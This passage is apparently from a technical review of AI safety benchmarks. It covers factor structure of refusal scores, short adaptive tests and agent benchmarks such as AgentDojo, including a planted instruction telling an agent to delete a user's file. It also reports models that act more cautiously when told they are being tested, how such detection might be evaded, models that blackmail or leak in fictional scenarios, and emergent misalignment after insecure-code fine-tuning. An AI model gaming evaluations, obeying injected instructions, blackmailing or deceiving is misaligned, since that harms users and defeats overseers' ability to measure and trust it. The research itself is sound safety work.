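HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between -0.67 and -0.77. The first two largely reward refusal, which OR-Bench-Hard penalises. This also helps explain why Desai and colleagues found separate traits for refusal and over-refusal. Their formula gave every item the same positive discrimination, so a single trait that raised one score and lowered the other would have looked like two traits.

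The truthfulness factor has almost no correlation with strictness (0.01). The contextual-harm factor correlates with strictness at 0.65, but its two benchmarks lack the strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard.

Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three. One of their checks supported two. They also analysed the items directly and measured how well the results predicted the answers of models left out of the analysis. Adding a second dimension improved a standard measure of prediction (the log-likelihood) by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Two was again the best number under a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They regard only the existence of at least two traits as firmly established, and describe the factor names as unvalidated summaries.

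That caution is worth taking seriously because the factors divide the benchmarks exactly as the grading methods do. Language models graded all four strictness benchmarks, and a search for set phrases graded both contextual-harm benchmarks. The other two used a classifier and a similarity measure. Randomly sorting the eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would match the methods this well once in 210 tries.

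Subject matter explains part of the match, since HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of harmful requests. But so do AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, and each ended up in a different factor. AdvBench's placement is especially puzzling because Cui and colleagues found in 2024 that it ranked models almost exactly as their own harmful requests did (0.991), and those rankings closely followed over-refusal. If nearly all newer models refuse AdvBench's requests, the few remaining differences could come from phrases the search missed.

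Saturation of this kind is common. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart and Botter, 2026) examined four datasets in the HELM Safety suite that might measure refusal of harmful requests, and found three of them saturated. Grading the same answers to all eight of Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks with each grading method would show how much the factors depend on the grader. The strictness factor would probably still appear, because the trade-off behind it also occurs when an experimenter changes only a model's instructions. The contextual-harm factor has much less independent support.

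### How few items reproduce a score

If a benchmark's items mostly measure one trait, a small number of them should give nearly the same result as all of them. In the two-parameter formula, the information that an item provides about a model is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of giving the rewarded answer. An item with a 50% chance provides 0.25 × a², and an item with a 95% chance provides less than a fifth of that. The best items therefore discriminate sharply and are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

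Rivera and colleagues used three-quarters of the models to build a fixed 25-item test for each factor, then tried the tests on the remaining models. The table shows the rank correlation with the full measurement for these tests and for 25 items drawn at random.

| Factor | Chosen items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

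The three tests together have 75 items, less than 2% of the suite. Careful selection matters most for truthfulness. For strictness, 25 randomly chosen items rank the models almost as well as thousands do, so most of the items in these benchmarks repeat what a few others already measure.

An adaptive test, which chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers, does better still. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten such items produced model rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmark. They estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer, and at 50 items random selection was as good or better for five of the eight benchmarks.

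A short test is useful for a developer who wants to test a model every week during training, but it can only reproduce the results of the benchmark it came from. If HarmBench mainly measures how strictly a model refuses, ten items from HarmBench will mainly measure that too.

### Models that become stricter when tested

A model could also refuse more during a test than it does in ordinary use. Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, while others received it only for one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

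A person-fit test flags models whose answers are improbable given their overall θ, such as a model that refuses difficult items but fails easy ones. It flagged 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but also wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. It flagged only 35% of the runs with caution throughout, because a uniformly cautious model gives the same pattern of answers as a model that is always strict.

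Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds. A third test compares individual answers with stored ones and can detect when a service has replaced one model with another of similar ability. Rivera and colleagues did not try these tests on models trained to evade them. A model that had behaved cautiously in every earlier evaluation would pass the comparison with earlier estimates, since those would be just as high.

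### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA is the clearest case of a benchmark whose interpretation depends on the analysis. It tracked general capability closely in 2024, but it helps define a separate truthfulness factor in Rivera and colleagues' study. Huang and Gu also found a separate factor for it in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), where they analysed 858 items from six benchmarks across a much larger panel of 5,055 models from a public leaderboard. They named three factors: quantitative reasoning, dominated by the arithmetic test GSM8K; procedural commonsense; and misconception resistance, on which TruthfulQA's items loaded most strongly.

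Older analyses also conflict. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), TruthfulQA shares a factor with MMLU and GSM8K (loadings of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.87 in one version of the analysis). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor across all its benchmarks, but reports a negative correlation between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. Since the benchmarks also load highly on the general factor, the negative correlation is presumably what remains after adjusting for it.

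These results conflict less than they seem to. Rivera and colleagues' study included no general test of knowledge or reasoning among its eight benchmarks. Their analysis can therefore show that TruthfulQA is separate from strictness but not from capability, so what they call truthfulness could partly be knowledge.

The scoring format differs too. In 2024, TruthfulQA scores correlated most strongly with capability when models picked an answer from a list. Rivera and colleagues instead had models write answers, and used a program called BLEURT-20 to measure their similarity to reference answers. When they collected answers from the same models again, the typical model got a different grade on 25% of the TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. Such noise weakens a benchmark's correlations with all the others and can make it look more distinct than it is.

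The choice of models may partly explain Huang and Gu's result. The 2024 study compared models from half a billion parameters upwards, so differences in size strongly affected every score. A public leaderboard has many fine-tuned versions of the same few models, which differ less in knowledge and more in how their makers trained them to answer. Format and missing capability tests cannot explain the result, because Huang and Gu's data included several capability benchmarks.

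Whether tests appear to measure the same thing also depends on the statistical method. Suppose three tests all correlate with each other at 0.50. A single general factor reproduces these correlations exactly if each test has a loading of 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.50. Three uncorrelated factors reproduce them just as well if each test has a loading of 0.94 on its own factor and 0.24 on the other two, because 2 × 0.94 × 0.24 + 0.24² is also about 0.50. From the same data, one researcher could report that the tests measure the same thing and another that each has its own factor. Huang and Gu used Varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and, as far as possible, makes each item depend mainly on one of them. This favours finding separate factors.

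TruthfulQA most plausibly measures both knowledge of common misconceptions and answering habits that fine-tuning can change. Knowledge has the larger effect on scores when the models differ greatly in size, and the habits are easier to see among models of similar size. Adding a capability score to Rivera and colleagues' table and scoring the same models on both TruthfulQA formats would test this directly.

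### Why an average misleads

Many suites report the plain average of their benchmarks as a model's overall safety. Of Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks, five reward refusing harmful requests and one, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless ones. Suppose the stricter model from the start of this section gained 20 points on each of the five, lost 20 on OR-Bench-Hard and stayed the same on the other two. Its average would rise by (5 × 20 − 20) / 8, or 10 points, although it had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

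With one test that rewards refusal and one that penalises it, the average would have been 75% both before (60% and 90%) and after (80% and 70%). Such an average is equivalent to Youden's J. The 10-point increase came entirely from having more tests that reward refusal than tests that penalise it, and that imbalance usually reflects which benchmarks happen to exist.

Averaging scores can also cancel out what they have in common. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is -0.18. When Rivera and colleagues reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation rose to 0.78, and 25 adaptive items could recover the combined ranking at 0.96 instead of 0.79. The reversed version is a much more consistent measure and a good one of strictness, but it would be a bad measure of safety because it gives models credit for refusing harmless requests.

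Stewart and Botter add that an average over datasets can hide saturation. They also found items on which models from different developers scored differently despite having the same overall refusal ability, so two models with equal averages may refuse different requests. Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct traits separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. For refusal, the simplest way to report traits separately is to publish the share of harmful requests refused alongside the share of comparable harmless requests refused, since J, d′ and c can all be calculated from those two numbers.

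## Agent safety benchmarks and correlations that change with the models chosen

A chatbot can only answer a request or refuse it, so two refusal rates describe much of its behaviour. An agent can also go wrong by obeying an instruction hidden in a web page or by breaking a rule to reach a target. Separate benchmarks cover these failures. In 2026, two research groups compared how several of these benchmarks rank the same models, and both found little agreement. But both tested only a few models, and one correlation went from strongly negative to almost zero when the researchers added more.

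### What the agent benchmarks score

R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise danger in records of what other agents did. The model labels each record safe or unsafe and takes no action itself.

InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. In one task from Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a ready-to-run version of the benchmark, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event. One of the planted instructions tells the agent to delete a file from the user's cloud drive. A program then checks the simulated workplace to see whether the attack succeeded.

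In AgentHarm, the user makes a harmful request that takes several steps to carry out, such as committing fraud. The score is the share of the task's grading criteria that the agent meets, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can reach by breaking an ethical or legal rule, with no attacker involved. LLM judges rate how serious any violation is.

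### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on all of these benchmarks except R-Judge. The table shows some of their results as percentages, where higher means less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
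| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. To measure agreement across all four benchmarks at once, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. For m benchmarks that each rank n models, one adds up every model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. With S as the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean,

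W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. Unrelated rankings give 1/m on average, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. If there are no ties, W also gives the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks:

average rho = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

Li and colleagues measured how closely four benchmarks agreed in ranking the 11 models that completed all of them. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. That W implies an average rank correlation of about -0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. They conclude that the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

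Ties make this figure less precise than it looks. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark gives almost no information about their order. With the usual correction for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.2, which is still below the average for unrelated rankings. Much of the AgentHarm ranking also depends on small differences, because ten of the 11 models scored between 4% and 20% on only 50 tasks. GPT-5.4 judged all the AgentHarm answers, including its own.

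The AgentDojo results are hard to reconcile with other evidence. In Li and colleagues' data, three leading models followed the planted instructions every time. Yet Inspect Evals lists an attack success rate of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which uses different attacks, reports rates of 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 58.1% for GPT-5.4. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used AgentDojo's standard attacks and found rates of at most 2.2% for seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

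Li and colleagues explain the 100% scores by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. As support, they note that models rank similarly across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but the rankings would be just as similar if the scores were inverted. An inversion is possible because they calculated attack success as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which Inspect Evals describes in a single line as both a measure of avoiding the attacker's goal and the attack success rate. Nobody has shown that the scores are inverted, and one result is evidence against it. Correcting an inversion would make Llama 4 Maverick, which did worst on InjecAgent, one of the more resistant models on AgentDojo.

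Reversing the direction of this one column would raise W to about 0.56, which unrelated rankings would rarely produce. Until someone checks which direction is correct, the study is weak evidence that agent benchmarks disagree.

### Three rankings of the same eighteen models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Only five had results on AgentDojo, too few for a useful correlation. In this table, scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means safer. The R-Judge column shows specificity, the share of safe records that the model labelled safe.

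| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge specificity. Across models with results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and -0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. With so few models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues expected the benchmarks to disagree because they test different behaviours, and do not conclude that any of them is faulty. They object only to using one score in place of another when choosing a model.

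Llama 3.1 8B's incompetence may have raised its safety score on AgentHarm, where failed attempts count as safe. On InjecAgent, the scoring program could read only 116 of the model's 300 outputs, and the model resisted the attack in 32% of those. Over all 300, its score would be 12% if every unreadable output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. More capable models tended to produce readable outputs more often (a correlation of 0.55), so how unreadable outputs are counted can change how safety appears to vary with capability.

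### A high R-Judge score without any judgement

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it labels unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model labels every record unsafe. Its recall is 1, because it misses nothing. Its precision is p, the share of records that really are unsafe. Putting these into the formula gives

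F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored had a lower F1, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records but missed many unsafe ones, and its F1 of 0.702 is barely higher than that of always answering "unsafe". Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer only 0.5.

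The choice of score also affects how strongly R-Judge correlates with capability. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with specificity. A researcher could therefore use the same answers to report that R-Judge mainly tracks capability or that it hardly does.

### Capability, task success and misconduct

Wang and colleagues then compared the models' capability scores with their results on three outside tests. To get the capability scores, they ran MMLU and GPQA themselves and averaged the standardised results, so the scores cover knowledge and reasoning but not tool use. The first test, τ²-bench, measures how often an agent completes a retail task in a multi-turn conversation. The second places the model in fictional scenarios and measures how often it avoids blackmailing someone or leaking information. The third uses forbidden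 requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, wrapped in three published jailbreak templates.

| Outside test | Correlation with capability, original panel | Correlation with capability, larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | Not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | -0.44 (21 models) | -0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

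In the original panel, more capable models completed more tasks but also blackmailed or leaked more often. The second correlation could be zero, since its 95% interval runs from -0.85 to 0.09. The evidence is firmer that capability relates differently to the two tests. Among the 20 models given both, the correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.48.

When Wang and colleagues added newer models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened, and among the 19 added models alone it was 0.07. The weakening could reflect a real difference in newer models or just chance, since the interval for the change from the original to the larger panel runs from -0.25 to 0.78. They did not repeat the retail tasks on the larger panel, so it is unknown whether the contrast between the two tests persists.

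None of the three safety benchmarks correlated detectably with success on the retail tasks after adjusting for capability, with partial correlations between -0.23 and 0.19. However, with 18 models the study had a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed moderate ones.

AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks had the strongest adjusted correlation, 0.72 across 19 models. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, AgentHarm through its actions and the jailbreak test through its text. The correlation is evidence that the two tests measure something similar, but it does not show that AgentHarm measures safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

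AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation (-0.01) with over-refusal on a benchmark called XSTest, which suggests that refusal strictness did not produce the agreement. The two tests that agreed both used OpenAI models as judges, but the correlation was still 0.67 when the researchers replaced the AgentHarm scores with refusal rates judged by Gemini. Missing results are a bigger problem, because two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have fallen to 0.46 and its interval would have included zero.

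### Sampling error in small panels

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm. Earlier, when they had results on both for seven models, the correlation was -0.64, as if models that were good at recognising safe behaviour were also more willing to do harm.

Fisher's method gives an approximate range for the correlation one would find in a very large panel of similar models. It first converts the correlation r to a scale on which the margin of error depends only on the number of models:

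z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

margin of error = 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = -0.64 and seven models, z is -0.76 and the margin is 1.96/√4, or 0.98. This gives a range for z of -1.74 to 0.22, or -0.94 to 0.22 when converted back to correlations. For r = 0.02 and 18 models, the same steps give correlations of -0.45 to 0.48. The first result was therefore compatible with no relationship, and the second is compatible with a moderate positive or negative one. The method works best for ordinary correlations and makes the ranges for rank correlations slightly too narrow.

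When Wang and colleagues repeatedly picked seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Unrelated scores would do so about as often. Another of their early correlations, between MMLU and R-Judge specificity, also shrank, from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20. Striking correlations in small sets of models tend to shrink because researchers follow up the ones that chance has made large.

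Precision improves slowly as a panel grows. If the measured correlation is zero, the 95% range is roughly as follows:

| Number of independent models | Range around zero |
|---|---|
| 7 | ±0.75 |
| 18 | ±0.47 |
| 40 | ±0.31 |
| 100 | ±0.20 |
| 400 | ±0.10 |

### Models from the same developer

These ranges assume that every model is an independent observation, but models from one developer tend to resemble each other, probably because of shared training. On the blackmail and leaking test, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.19, although these models from different developers had about the same capability scores. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the remaining variation in resisting jailbreaks.

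Models with similar capability scores can also differ in how often human attackers succeed against them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow planted instructions in 8.5% of attempts and Kimi K2 in 4.8%, although both models scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond.

The relationship between capability and safety can even change direction from one developer to another. Wang and colleagues calculated it separately for the six developers with at least four models in the larger panel:

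| Developer | Capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.71 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Google | -0.60 | -0.40 | 4 |
| Meta | -0.40 | -0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | -1.00 | -0.40 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0.59 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Qwen | -0.90 | 0.80 | 5 |

Each of these figures is very uncertain, because four models would fall into a perfect order, rising or falling, by chance one time in 12. Still, the spread is a reason not to read the overall correlation of -0.16 as the effect of making any given developer's models more capable. The correlation could be positive in a panel with more OpenAI and Anthropic models, and negative in one with more Mistral and Qwen models.

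Biologists have the same difficulty when they compare related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that related species provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and in extreme cases no more than a single species. Ignoring this produces intervals that are too narrow. A simple formula estimates the loss when every developer contributes m models and the scores of models from the same developer correlate at r:

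effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 40 models from eight developers, m is 5. If r is 0.5, the effective number is 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13. That many independent models would give a range of roughly ±0.55 around zero, compared with ±0.31 for 40. The formula strictly applies to an average score. For a correlation between two unrelated scores, the product of their two values of r replaces r in the formula. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the 40 models count as 20.

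Resampling whole developers, as Desai and colleagues did with model families, accounts for this. Fisher's method would give a range of about 0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. When Wang and colleagues resampled the eight developers instead, the range was 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was 0.02 with all developers included, and ranged from -0.22 to 0.39 when one developer at a time was left out.

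A developer's name is only a rough guide to which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares models' internal parameters and finds that Mistral AI's Miqu-70B is not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. If developers do not publish the parameters, outputs can help identify related models. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs known model families from the text that models produce, and tests whether closeness in the resulting family tree predicts benchmark scores. Asking one model the same question many times does not create more independent cases because, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes, the answers all come from the same distribution.

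### Unreliable tests make correlations smaller

Too few models can make a correlation too high or too low. Random errors in the scores, by contrast, usually pull it towards zero. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. If the errors on two tests are unrelated,

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

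If two tests each have a reliability of 0.70 and their true correlation is 0.80, their observed correlation would be 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.56. Someone who saw only the 0.56 could conclude that the tests measure partly different properties, when they are actually noisy measures of nearly the same one.

One way to estimate reliability is to split a test's items into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Since a half is less reliable than the whole, researchers then correct the result for length:

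reliability = 2 × correlation between halves / (1 + correlation between halves)

Wang and colleagues obtained reliabilities of at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so random variation between items cannot explain why these benchmarks rank models differently. The blackmail and leaking test had a lower reliability of 0.70, calculated from a correlation of 0.54 between models' scores on its two scenarios.

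This noticeably changes the correlation with capability. The two capability benchmarks had reliabilities of about 0.97, so the formula's square root is √(0.70 × 0.97), or 0.82. A measured correlation of -0.44 would then correspond to a true one of about -0.53. Dividing by 0.82 also widens the margin of error, so the correction does not make the result more certain.

Comparing halves of a test also misses errors that affect both halves. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark. If a provider had changed a model's settings the week of the run, scores on the two halves could match perfectly, but a second run could still give a different score.

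### Tests that nearly every model passes

A test can also be too easy to distinguish between models. Li and colleagues chose the harder of InjecAgent's two settings because most models had attack success rates near zero on the standard one, but ten of the 11 models in their main analysis still scored exactly zero. InjecAgent therefore could not rank 45 of the 55 pairs of models. A low correlation between such a test and another one does not mean that the properties they measure are unrelated.

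Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their jailbreak test. Their first version used a single role-play template, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request. Its adjusted correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. With three templates, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to 0.72, so the first version alone would have led them to underestimate how closely the two tests agree.

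Harder attacks can reveal differences between models that look equally safe. *On Task, Off Track* reports that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against both Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. Attacks that aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's actual task succeeded 3.4% of the time against Claude and 13.1% against GLM. At rates below 1%, one or two successful attacks can decide a model's rank, so correlations between standard AgentDojo scores and other tests of the newest models would mean very little.

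The opposite problem arises if nearly every model fails. Whether a test is too easy or too hard also depends on which models are tested. A benchmark that separates small open models well may give every leading model the same score, so its correlations need rechecking whenever the set of models changes.

### What a panel needs before its correlations generalise

A researcher first has to decide which models the conclusion is about. For example, a hospital choosing between this year's leading models needs correlations calculated from models of that kind. A correlation calculated across models of widely varying size may reflect little more than the difference between the smallest and the largest.

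The number of unrelated developers then matters more than the number of models. By the formula above, with r at 0.5, 400 models from eight developers count as fewer than 16 independent ones, and adding more models from the same developers cannot raise that count above 16. Each developer should still contribute several models of different capability, so that researchers can tell whether safety changes with capability within a developer's range or only differs between developers.

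Researchers should run every test on every model and fix the rules for missing or unreadable results before they see any scores. Otherwise two correlations may differ only because they come from different models. Scores on each test need to vary enough to distinguish the models, and repeated runs should show that the models' ranking is stable. For any correlation that others will rely on, researchers should also report the developer-level checks that Wang and colleagues made, which were leaving out each developer in turn and resampling whole developers.

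The best check is to predict the correlation in models that nobody has tested yet. Wang and colleagues came close to this. Before testing the last group of added models, they predicted that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks would be between -0.20 and 0.25 in the combined panel, and it was -0.16. But that panel included the 21 models that had prompted the prediction. In the 13 models of the last group alone, the correlation was 0.01, and with so few models, Fisher's method gives a range of about -0.54 to 0.56 for the true value.

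## Training and test recognition as causes that move many safety scores at once

Models from one developer often get similar safety scores, probably because they share training methods. Comparing released models cannot confirm this, since models from one developer also share data and design. To test it, researchers can train copies of one model on material that differs in a single respect, then give every copy the same safety tests. If several scores differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in training caused those gaps.

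### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that it wanted to take over the world. They named this effect emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough, and what the examples imply about their author's intentions seems to matter too.

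The best-known figures from that study come from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On those questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with a wider range of tests, training one copy of GPT-4o on insecure code and another on secure code. The scores are percentages, and higher means safer.

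| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| MACHIAVELLI | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Completing 240 sentences | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| The eight original questions | – | 95.7 | 84.1 |
| The 48 questions | – | 89.9 | 83.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

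The two trained copies have the same developer, size and release date, so none of these can explain the gaps of 6.5 to 23.1 points on the first six tests. Including both copies in a panel would raise the correlations among those six tests but barely raise their correlations with StrongREJECT. The copy trained on insecure code still refused nearly all harmful requests, so a developer who ran only refusal tests would have noticed almost no difference.

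The last three of the six tests all rate open-ended answers for general alignment, so the six drops in score should not be counted as six separate findings. The size of a drop also depends on which model is used as the baseline. On TruthfulQA, the copy trained on insecure code scored 12 points below the original model but 19.5 points below the copy trained on secure code, because training on secure code raised the score by 7.5 points.

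### Models in which the scores move separately

Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models, most of them twice with different random seeds. Only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, became measurably more misaligned in both runs on the sentence test, which has openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Both were among the largest models in the study. Three others did so in only one run.

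Scores on the sentence test and TruthfulQA often moved separately. Of roughly two dozen training runs, 7 lowered the sentence test score, 13 lowered the TruthfulQA score, and 5 lowered both. If the two declines were unrelated, we would expect about four runs (7 × 13 / 24) to show both. The declines therefore occurred together hardly more often than by chance, and GPT-4o, on which nearly every score fell at once, is not typical.

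Training on reckless medical advice had a wider effect than training on insecure code. It lowered the sentence score in all 12 models and the TruthfulQA score in seven. But some of the sentences concern people's safety and welfare, so part of the drop in the sentence score is just the models repeating what they learned.

Broad misalignment can also appear later than the narrow skill. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, but its sentence score was still about equal to that of the copy trained on secure code. Stopping early would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it occurred, while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

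Small details of the training data can change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but the reversal depended largely on differences in response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. An experiment with a control group shows that the training data caused a change, but it may not show which feature of the data was responsible.

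### Eight behaviours in 104 trained models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misconduct separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained each of eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, incorrect financial advice and sycophantic answers. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The 3,202 test items come from existing benchmarks, such as MASK for deception and BBQ for discrimination. They did not count items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad legal advice did not look broadly misaligned just for giving more bad legal advice.

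They express each change as a share of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's deception rate rises from 60% to 80%, the shift is 0.2/0.4, or 0.50. A rise from 10% to 30% in another behaviour is also 20 percentage points, but the shift is only 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. This measure makes the shifts for deception look large because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of the test cases before the training.

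The table shows the average shifts for five of the models. Higher means less safe here.

| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Discrimination | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
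| Gemma 4 31B | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Almost every score got worse in Ministral, while only deception changed much in Gemma 4. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method adjusts only part of that model's unusual architecture. Across all eight models, the rank correlations between score shifts, calculated from the published averages, are 0.95 for hallucination and discrimination, 0.48 for hallucination and deception, and 0.31 for sycophancy and deception. The two lower figures are very uncertain with only eight models, but they suggest that shifts in deception have some separate causes.

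A single overall score therefore measures how much a model changed better than it identifies which behaviours changed. The share of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift across the eight behaviours. But in 68% of the pairs of trained models with identical shares, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20.

Capability loss explains little of this. For the four behaviours on which lost knowledge could look like misconduct, including deception and hallucination, the average shift was 0.26 after harmful training and -0.02 in the controls. Ministral may be an exception, since it also lost nearly 7 points on the capability tests. The small shifts for weapons questions are less certain, because the LLM judges agreed poorly with a human annotator on them. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on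 each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much a second run can differ.

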